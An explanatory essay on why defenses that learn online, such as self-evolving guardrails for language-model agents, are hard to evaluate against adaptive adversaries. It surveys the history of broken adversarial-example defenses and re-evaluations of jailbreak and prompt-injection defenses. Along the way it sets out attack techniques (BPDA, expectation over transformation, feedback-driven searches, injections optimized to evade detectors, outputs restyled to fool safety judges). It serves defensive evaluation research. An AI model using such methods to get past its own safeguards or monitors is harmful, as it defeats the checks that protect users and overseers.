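# Why defenses that learn online are hard to evaluate fairly against adaptive adversaries

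## What is a defense that learns online, and what would a test of it measure?

In machine-learning security, a defense is anything that developers add to a model to keep it working while someone tries to make it fail. It can be a filter in front of a chatbot, a training method for an image classifier, or a page of written instructions. Most defenses stay as their developers left them, but a learning defense changes during use in response to the inputs or attacks it encounters.

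*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example that protects agents, programs that use a language model to call tools and act on a user's behalf. After the agent finishes each task, a judge (a separate call to the same model) reads the full record. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, the system writes a short rule about what to check and how to respond next time, and it retrieves that rule when a similar request arrives. The stock of rules changes while the model's weights stay fixed. Such a system is awkward to test because the test itself changes it, so the system is different at the end of the test from what it was at the start.

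### The basic vocabulary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. In the standard case, an attacker changes each pixel in a photograph of a frog too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier labels the photograph a truck.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around the restrictions on a language model's outputs, for instance by asking for weapon-making instructions as background for a spy novel. Prompt injection exploits applications that paste untrusted text into the same prompt as trusted instructions. For example, an agent reading its user's email might obey a message that says "forward this inbox to the address below". *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as a user defying the model's designer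 and a prompt injection as an outsider trying to override what the user wanted.

A threat model specifies what a defense is supposed to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines it by assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A spam filter's threat model might assume that the attacker wants one message delivered, knows what kind of filter is in place, and can send a hundred trial messages a day. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the system, including its parameters, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of a chatbot can.

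Learning makes it harder to specify what an attacker knows, because an attacker may know exactly how a defense learns but not what it has learned so far. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A learned memory meets neither condition well, because wiping it removes the protection it provides, and an attacker can infer some of its contents from which attempts stop working.

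Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked goals, on which the attacker succeeds, and the choice between them can change the number enormously. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) counted attempts in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard an account with instructions to a language model and try to break into one another's accounts. They found that 7.9% of 415,644 attacks on other players succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published jailbreak rates usually count goals instead, and the rules for when a goal counts as reached vary. In one published comparison that they examined, one method was scored on a single response per harmful request and its rival on the best of 392. A request that works 1% of the time per try will work at least once in 392 tries with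 probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

The usual measure for image classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them within agreed limits. A classifier that labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly before an attack and 55 of the 100 correctly after it has a robust accuracy of 55%. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that a measured value is only an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack might find alterations that the tester's attack missed. Better attacks have often found such alterations, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used them to get past thirteen published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

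### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers use the phrase "adaptive attack" for two different things. In the literature on image classifiers, it mostly means that the attacker has studied the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense. If the defenders then change the defense, the attacker must account for the new version. This definition doesn't require the attacker to observe any results. For example, someone could read the source code of a keyword filter, write one misspelled request that gets past it, and send it once.

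In its other sense, "adaptive" means that the attacker reacts to feedback. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected what they call adaptive attacks from a public game whose players try to get a password out of a chatbot, revising each prompt after seeing the last reply. Le and colleagues use the word in much the same way. Their "adaptive" attackers are two earlier, general-purpose programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which query the defended agent and refine their prompts based on its answers. Nasr and colleagues ask for attackers who do both, modifying their strategy to counter a defense's design and using the scores from each round of attempts to shape the next.

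From here on, an adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it targets, and a feedback-driven attack is one that uses the result of each attempt to revise the next. An attack can be either, both or neither.

An attack can also lose one of these properties when it is used in an experiment. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail with a growing memory against six jailbreak methods, several of which refine a prompt over many rounds. The researchers ran the methods against the protected model, then tested every defense in the comparison on the resulting prompts. The defenses therefore faced a static attack suite, a list fixed before the test, even though feedback had been used to write it.

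### What changes, and for how long

The defense state is everything in a defense that can change between inputs, including weights, stored rules, memory, and thresholds. The most useful distinction between defenses is how long a change to that state lasts.

A fixed defense never changes. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for screening requests to a language model, has the same weights on its millionth request as on its first.

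An adaptive test-time defense runs an optimization on each input or batch before making a prediction. Croce and colleagues divide the designs for image classifiers into those that clean up, or purify, the input and those that adjust the classifier's parameters or internal activations. One purifier they examined takes 20 optimization steps on an image, classifies the result, and carries nothing over to the next image. Another corrects each image using the others in its batch, so an image's label depends on which images are processed with it. Evaluators must therefore specify in the threat model whether the attacker controls one image or the whole batch.

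A defense can also change for the length of a session. Pfister and colleagues tried a defense that counts how often a user has triggered an alarm and ends the conversation once the count reaches a limit. The count resets to zero when a new session starts.

Persistent defenses keep what they learn across users and tasks. Examples include the rules of Le and colleagues and Membrane, in which each memory entry pairs the conditions for refusing a harmful request with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless one. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes an agent defense that revises its own runtime checks after newly observed failures. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes a system that keeps a library of small executable checking tools. The system audits these tools separately because a tool it generates can itself contain a vulnerability.

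Some defenses change in rounds, as developers collect attacks, retrain or rewrite the defense, and release the new version. *Rapid Response* (2024) reports that after a single example of each jailbreak strategy, two such methods cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold. People also update defenses by hand. In Tensor Trust, owners who came back within a week of a breach had changed their defense in 78% of cases. The success rate of attacks from the same family (attacks that share a technique but differ in wording or detail) then fell by 24.5 percentage points against these owners, relative to other defenders.

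A defense can change without learning. A service that switches among three classifiers every hour is a moving-target defense, but an attack at noon doesn't affect which classifier the service uses at one o'clock.

### States, updates and histories

A little notation covers all of these cases. Write s_t for the defense state when attempt t arrives, and o_t for what the defense observes of that attempt, such as the input, its own response and perhaps a judge's verdict. The update rule U turns the two into the next state:

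s_(t+1) = U(s_t, o_t)

For a fixed defense, U returns s_t. For a defense that resets after each input, U returns the starting state s_0. A defense retrained in rounds keeps the same state until the round ends, and a moving-target defense that learns nothing updates its state based on the time and ignores o_t. In the session defense of Pfister and colleagues, s_t is the number of alarms so far. With a limit of three alarms, this count was enough to stop 75% of the attacks that every one of the researchers' single-message checks had missed, because the same attackers had set off alarms earlier in the session.

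Defenses that learn online differ in what they count as an observation. The system of Le and colleagues stores nothing from attempts that the agent refused, so its state changes only when the judge finds harm. Membrane passes every verdict to its update step, including those on correct decisions. A wrong verdict changes the state as easily as a right one. Le and colleagues found that the judge marked some benign tasks as harmful when they had steps that look harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden web service. The resulting rules blocked similar benign tasks.

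The attacker has a matching rule. Let h_(t−1) stand for everything the attacker has seen up to the previous attempt. The next attack is then

a_t = A(h_(t−1))

which is, in simplified form, how Le and colleagues define their adversary. For a static attack suite, A ignores the history and takes the next item on the list. When both rules are running, an attempt may succeed, and it may also change what the following attempt will face. The chance of success belongs to the pair (a_t, s_t), and it shifts when either one moves, so it also matters who moves last.

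### Four answers to "how robust is it?"

For a fixed defense, one success rate against a well-chosen attack goes a long way. For a learning defense the question splits into four.

A snapshot test evaluates the defense in a single state, s_t, by attacking a frozen copy. Choi and colleagues do this in their main experiments, where they freeze Membrane's memory after a warm-up to make the comparison with fixed guards fair.

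An evaluator can count the attacker's successes over a horizon, which is the number of interactions over which the defense is scored. If y_t is 1 when attempt t succeeds and 0 otherwise, the total over T attempts is y_1 + … + y_T. Le and colleagues aim to minimize the average of this sum. In one run against X-Teaming, the cumulative success rate was 23.4% with no defense, 13.4% when they froze the defense's memory after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when they let it keep learning.

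A test can also measure the attack success rate after learning has settled. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues kept one attack method out of the warm-up and then sent Membrane a long stream of it. The guard had to decide on each query before learning from it. A persuasion attack on agents succeeded 73.9% of the time against the frozen memory and 34.5% in the final part of the stream.

The last quantity is the attacker's effort per success, which Pfister and colleagues measure as "attacks per exploit". In a trial by Le and colleagues, AutoDAN-Turbo got an undefended model to comply with 98 of 100 harmful requests, at a median of 3 rounds each. Against their learning defense it succeeded on 10, at a median of 11.5 rounds. Those medians exclude the rounds spent on the 90 requests that failed, so the total number of rounds per success rose by much more. Nasr and colleagues deliberately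 set this quantity aside and ask only whether an attacker with ample computing power can break the defense.

A small invented log shows how much the four can differ. The defense starts with no rules. After each breach, it stores a rule that blocks the whole family of attacks to which that breach belongs.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
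| Attack family | A | A | B | B | B | C | A | C | B | A |
| Attacker succeeds | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The attacker succeeds in 30% of the ten attempts overall, but in none of the last four. The average is 3.3 attempts per success, though successes become harder to get. The first takes one attempt, the second takes two more, and the third takes three more. The snapshot result depends on when the tester copies the defense. Replaying all ten attacks gives 10 successes against the empty starting state, 6 after the first breach, 2 after the second and none after the third.

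Suppose a fixed filter faces the same ten attacks and lets attempts 4 and 9 through. It does better than the learning defense on the overall attack success rate (20% against 30%) and on attempts per successful attack (5 against 3.3). It does worse on the last four attempts, where it still lets one through, and in comparison with any snapshot of the learning defense taken after the third breach. Over a hundred attempts from the same three families, the learning defense would still have been breached only three times, and the filter, at the same rate, about twenty times. If all ten attempts served a single goal, such as stealing one password, both defenses failed completely.

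A defense can score perfectly on all four measures by refusing every request, so each score needs to be reported with a measure of how the defense affects ordinary users. In the persuasion stream, Membrane's refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0% while attack success fell.

A test makes the defense look stronger than it is when it uses only a few attack families chosen in advance. The log would still end at zero even if an untested fourth family, D, got through every time. A test makes the defense look weaker than it is when it gives the attacker unlimited tries at a frozen copy, because in real use some of those tries would have changed the defense before the attacker finished searching.

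## Why have so many robustness results been overturned?

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy because each image has too many permitted alterations to check them all. An attack that fools the classifier proves that the image is vulnerable, but a failed attack can mean either that the image is safe or that the search was poor.

Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that this bound is often far below the true value. Suppose an attack fools 40 of 100 images and a certificate covers 20 of the others. The true robust accuracy is then between 20% and 60%. If a second attack fools only 30 images, all of which the first one missed, the upper bound drops to 30%, although the second attack alone would have given an upper bound of 70%.

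Random testing can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. One working attack is also enough to refute a claim of robustness, while the defender has to rule out every attack, so further attacks can only lower a robustness estimate. This explains why the corrections were downward, but not why so many first estimates were wrong by 50 points or more.

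### Distillation and detectors

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient. The attacker picks a loss, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and calculates its gradient, which is how the loss would change with each pixel. The attacker then adjusts each pixel slightly to raise the loss, clips the image to the allowed limits, and repeats. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

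Defensive distillation was an early defense that seemed to stop such attacks. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. Distillation trains one network with its logits divided by a constant T, then uses that network's probabilities as labels to train a second network in the same way. Once in use, the second network runs without the division. With T = 100, the success rate of the attack the developers used fell to 0.45%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also stopped a second attack, the fast gradient sign method.

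*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why the original attack failed. During training, the network had compensated for the division by making its logits much larger, so that their absolute values summed to 482 on average instead of 5.8. The attack chose pixels by their effect on the logits and treated a change of a given size as equally important whatever the logit's starting value. But raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the answer. The attack already had this flaw, and distillation made it much worse.

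Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again, followed the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and simplified how the attack chose pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no protection. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three new attacks that always succeeded, with or without distillation.

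Other researchers tried to detect altered images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. Against attacks tailored to the detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

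One of these detectors was a second network trained to tell altered images of handwritten digits from natural ones. It caught 98% of new attack images made against the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into one classifier with an additional class, "adversarial", which it outputs exactly when the detector flags an image. Any image that the merged classifier labels as the wrong digit therefore fools both networks. Attacking the merged classifier worked every time and needed only about a tenth more distortion than attacking the original classifier alone. The choice of loss function for the attack was critical, and the most obvious choice often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

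### Two tools for recovering a gradient

By 2018, iterative gradient attacks were the standard test, and many new defenses appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness, all from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

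A defense can spoil the gradient by including an operation with no useful derivative, by adding randomness so that each calculation gives a different gradient, or by chaining so many computations together that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. In each case, alterations that fool the classifier may still exist, but the attack can't find them.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with operations that have no useful derivative. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image, and one pixel has the value 0.42. Nudging it to 0.43 changes nothing, because both values round to 0.4. The calculated gradient is zero, and an ordinary attack gets stuck. With BPDA, the attacker does the following:

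1. Run the image x through the real preprocessing step g and then the classifier f, exactly as the defended system would.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the rounded image g(x), where a useful gradient exists.
3. Use that gradient as if it applied to x itself. In effect, the attacker pretends on the way back that g returns its input unchanged and so has a derivative of 1.
4. Move x a small step, clip it to the allowed limits, and start again.

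In symbols, the approximation at a particular image x̂ is

∇f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at g(x̂)

If a higher pixel value helps the attacker, repeated steps will push the pixel past 0.45, where it rounds to 0.5 and the classifier's input changes. The method works because g(x) is close to x. For an operation that changes its input more drastically, the attacker substitutes another smooth function that resembles it. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker has to keep the real operation on the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced it on both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed or did far worse.

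They used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (on a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000). Its developers had reported 50% accuracy under attack, or 80% when combined with adversarial training, which trains a network on attack images recalculated as it learns. BPDA cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding had weakened the network. The developers' own results contained a warning sign, because attack images made on a different model had reduced accuracy to 67% while their white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full knowledge of the network should never do worse than one without it.

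Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make adversarial examples that still fool a classifier from other angles and viewpoints. An attacker facing a randomized defense has a similar problem, because the alteration has to work for whatever random transformation t the defense draws next. The attacker therefore optimizes the average result over all draws. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, a sample of n draws is enough to estimate it:

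∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) × [∇f(t_1(x)) + … + ∇f(t_n(x))]

At each step, the attacker draws n fresh transformations, computes a gradient for each, and uses the average to update the image. Averaging tends to cancel out the parts of the gradient that are specific to a single draw.

One ICLR defense switched off neurons at random. Its developers had tested it with one step along one random gradient, but an attack that averaged gradients over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another defense resized and padded each image at random. Its developers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random transformations, reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful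 only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

The two defenses that left the gradient usable both used forms of adversarial training. Their claims held up, and were also more modest than those of the other defenses. At the attack strengths their developers had specified, the two defenses kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

### Better practice, same result

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist. For example, testers should confirm that an attack succeeds more often when it is allowed to change the image more, that doubling the number of attack steps no longer helps, and that attacks using gradients do better than attacks that ignore them. The guide warns against following the list mechanically, because a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses known at the time did not.

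Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet most of the thirteen defenses they bypassed had already been tested this way by their own developers. This shows that a developer's adaptive evaluation can be badly incomplete, but it doesn't give a failure rate for defenses in general, because the thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas.

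The attacks that worked used only well-known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without reworking it for their own. Others had chosen a loss that was a poor proxy for attack success, so even a perfect search could have missed a working attack. Complicated defenses had also led to complicated attacks, when directly targeting one or two important components was often enough. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

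### What a standard test can cover

Evaluators can automate part of their work if the defenses are similar enough. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the fourth is a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on images where the earlier ones failed, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Using different attacks helps because a classifier may completely defeat one kind but not the others, and because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. The settings are fixed, so developers can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

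RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 models on a public leaderboard. To keep the scores reliable, it excludes three kinds of classifier: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with any randomness, and those that run an optimization while classifying. A randomized classifier may label the same image differently on two runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. Calculating the gradient through an optimization loop is very hard or takes a great deal of computation. Croce and colleagues found no standard evaluation that works well across such defenses. They acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift the restrictions if a reliable method appears.

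The benchmark excludes most adaptive test-time defenses, nine of which Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-examined in 2022. A defense that learns from earlier inputs also doesn't fit the benchmark, because it treats a classifier as a fixed function from an image to a set of scores.

### Testing the attack

An attack may fail because the defense is robust or because the attack is too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing the attack by planting a weakness in the defense and checking whether the attack finds it.

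For each test image, the tester generates some slightly altered copies and others altered right up to the allowed limit. The tester then retrains only the network's last layer to classify the two groups differently. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is an adversarial example for the original image, so the tester knows that a successful attack exists. The tester then runs the original attack on this modified network. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images, and they compare it with random guessing to check that the test isn't too easy.

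The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One of the two used a detector, but its developers had evaluated it with an attack that did not target the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector cut its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

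In the other case, the developers' attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the code and found that the developers had not frozen the statistics in the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through it, so the model's behavior changed while the attack was running. With these layers frozen and 75 attack steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted weakness, and robust accuracy on the real defense fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. Freezing the model was the right correction because the changes were a bug. But a learning defense is designed to change during use, so freezing it would turn the evaluation into a snapshot test.

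Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the attack itself worked but its users had given it the wrong target labels. The test also needs adjusting for classifiers with an unusual last layer. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that evaluations still use unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets. Their benchmark ranks existing implementations of gradient attacks so testers can pick a reliable one.

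### The same errors with language models

Attacks on language models are harder to automate than attacks on image classifiers. Text is made of separate words and symbols, so an attacker can't adjust it gradually like the brightness of a pixel, and a small change in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Many developers have therefore tested their defenses on fixed collections of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs on small budgets. Nasr and colleagues believe this left the evaluation of language-model defenses in a worse state than that of image classifiers a decade earlier.

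*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on two agents built on small open models. It used 100 test cases and gave the attacker white-box access. Without a defense, plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases against one agent and 9% against the other. Most defenses lowered the 56% rate, one of them to 12%. But attacks optimized against each defense succeeded in more than half of the cases for every combination of agent and defense tested.

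To attack detectors, Zhan and colleagues optimized injections both to make the agent obey and to evade detection, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with images in 2017. One detector flagged 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the optimized ones against one agent and 10% against the other. The low attack success rates under plain injections were therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. Because the experiments used small models and an attacker with full knowledge of the system, they don't show how often an outsider would succeed.

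The broadest re-evaluation so far is by Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026), who tested twelve defenses of four kinds: special prompts, training on known attacks, separate detectors, and checks that depend on information hidden from the attacker. They used four kinds of attack. The first followed gradients, the second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, and the third had a language model revise promising attempts in an evolutionary search. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In all four, the attacker repeatedly proposes a prompt, scores the result, and uses the best attempts to produce the next ones.

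The attacks had generous but not enormous budgets: up to 800 queries per scenario for the search, and 32 sessions of five rounds per goal for the reinforcement-learning attack. They succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most defenses, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The researchers checked the successes by hand because automated judges can be fooled.

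The table shows results for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested on scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the median number of queries excludes scenarios where the search failed.

| Defense | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
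|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

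PIGuard held up best against the search, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The results also depended on the base model. With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even without a defense, while the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates, but did not show this. They also left out designs in which the agent plans all its actions before reading any untrusted text. These designs make the attack impossible in most of the chosen scenarios, but they suit only a limited set of tasks.

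An attack can adapt by using feedback or by using knowledge of the defense, and in one test of the defense MELON, feedback alone was enough for most of the attack's success. MELON repeats the agent's run with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search that used feedback but had no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios. When the researchers gave the search a full description of MELON, the rate rose to 95%.

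At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the humans, because many people attacked each scenario while the search had a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The participants didn't know whether a defense was in place, so they relied on feedback alone.

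### A target that stays still

All of these evaluations assume that the defense doesn't change during the attack (s_t = s_0 for every attempt t). The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps, and each step builds on the last only if both apply to the same model. EOT allows for a defense that behaves randomly, but the attacker averages over draws from a distribution that doesn't change in response to the attack. AutoAttack runs all four of its attacks against the same classifier.

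The attacks on language models also depend on the defense staying the same between attempts. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack on one defense, Data Sentinel, began with simple prompts that all failed. It then found a few that partly worked and refined them into a precise attack. In the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one Gemini model from 11.1% to 0.4%, or about one success per 250 submissions, but it did not change in response to the failed ones.

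Newer tests can explicitly make the same assumption, that the defender does not learn from earlier rounds. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defender's earlier replies and changes its approach from round to round. The success rate is only 0% to 1% when just the attacker's first turn is counted, so a test without later rounds would miss nearly all the successful attacks. But the defenders have no memory and treat each round as a new interaction.

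The assumption is correct for a fixed defense, but when a defense learns, a late attempt may fail either because the defense has learned to stop it or because the attacker was using feedback from before the defense changed.

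## Why does a fixed set of attacks overstate the robustness of a defense that learns?

A fixed set of attacks doesn't change as the defense learns, so whatever the defense learns from the early attacks remains useful against the later ones. A real attacker whose method stops working can switch to another. A low attack success rate may therefore be accurate for the fixed set but underestimate how often such an attacker could succeed. Four mechanisms can lower the measured rate, and several may occur in the same evaluation.

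### Repeated attack families

Benchmarks often apply each of a few attack techniques to a long list of harmful requests. With a fixed defense, the extra examples only make the estimate of robustness more precise, but a defense that learns can use the first few examples of a technique to recognize the rest.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defense that writes and stores a rule after an attack succeeds. The rule describes the attack's "wrapper", the structure around the harmful request, and leaves out the topic. One attacker asked for a science-fiction story with nested layers of characters who work out how to exploit software vulnerabilities. The resulting rule later blocked the same nested story when the request was about firearms.

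Hu and Hooi tested four jailbreak methods, each in its own stream of attacks. On a Gemini 3 Flash model, attack success fell to near zero for all four after the first batch of 20 prompts. Since every prompt in a stream used the same method, one good rule could cover the whole stream. The experiment shows that the rules generalize across topics, but not how the defense would perform when the method changes. Hu and Hooi also report that the defense withstood an attack that combined wrappers to avoid triggering the rules, but they give no success rate for it.

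Some repetition of attacks is realistic. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) presents a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. It describes how someone discovers a jailbreak and shares it online, and others then adopt it at scale. A defense that learns from the first few cases could stop many of the copies. Attackers also modify known jailbreaks, so *Rapid Response* scores a defense separately on strategies it has seen and on unseen variants of them.

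What a defense learns from one family of attacks can also help against others, though less. Choi and colleagues filled Membrane's memory using one jailbreak method, froze it, and tested it on the others. They measured F1, which here combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones allowed. On requests to a chatbot, F1 averaged 92.8% against the same method and 80.8% against different ones. With an empty memory, Membrane scored roughly 60% on a similar mix of attacks, so switching to an unfamiliar method removed about a third of the gain from memory.

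### Long streams

Suppose a defense permanently blocks an attack family after that family's first success. The test suite has four families, all of which appear within the first eight attacks. The attacker then succeeds exactly four times, however long the test runs. The table compares this attacker with one who introduces a new family every ten attempts.

| Attempts | Successes with four families | Attack success rate | Successes with a new family every ten attempts | Attack success rate |
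|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 80 | 4 | 5% | 8 | 10% |
| 400 | 4 | 1% | 40 | 10% |

The attack success rate on the fixed suite is 50%, 5% or 1%, depending only on when the tester stops. With F families and T attempts, the rate is F/T, so a tester can make it as low as desired by adding more attacks from the same families. An attacker who brings a new family every m attempts keeps the rate at about 1/m. With m = 10, this attacker succeeds 40 times in 400 attempts, compared with four times for the fixed suite, although the defense works as designed in both cases.

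The length of the test can also change which defense looks better, since the attack success rate stays about the same for a fixed filter but falls for a learning defense. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that aren't comparable. Comparing cumulative rates from streams of different lengths would be another example.

These are percentages of attempts. If a tester counts goals instead, a longer test has the opposite effect because more attempts give the attacker more chances at each goal, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes.

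### Attacks prepared for a different target

An attacker who refines a prompt by trial and error tailors it to the system that gives the feedback. If a tester then uses the prompt against a different system, the prompt may fail simply because it was tailored to the first one.

Jain and colleagues measured this effect with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks and replayed each sequence three times against each model. The replays succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the original target, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. Success also depended on the direction of transfer, as sequences found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

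Each update changes a learning defense slightly. Successive versions of a defense are much more alike than models from different companies, so an attack probably loses far less effectiveness after one update than attacks did in this experiment. But a prompt written before the test begins may have to work after dozens of updates.

Choi and colleagues tested Membrane on prompts found by searching against the model without its guard, so the searches never adapted to the guard's refusals or to anything in its memory. They acknowledge that they did not model an attacker who knows both the guard's instructions and its memory.

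### When the same errors affect learning and scoring

Many learning defenses rely on a judge to detect successful attacks, and the evaluation relies on a grader to do the same. If the judge and the grader miss the same attacks, the defense never learns to stop them and the evaluation never counts them.

Suppose 100 different attacks all work against an undefended model, and the judge fails to recognize 20 of the harmful responses, so the defense learns to stop only the other 80 attacks. If the grader misses the same 20, the measured attack success rate falls to zero while the true rate is 20%. If the grader also misses a fifth of harmful responses but its errors are independent of the judge's, it will catch about 16 of the 20, for a measured rate of about 16%.

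*Position* (2025), which argues that research on adversarial attacks against language models is not making progress, similarly warns that a defense whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly even if it doesn't work on prompts where the judge fails. Judges can fail often. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of a model's output could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered outputs specifically to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful response as safe.

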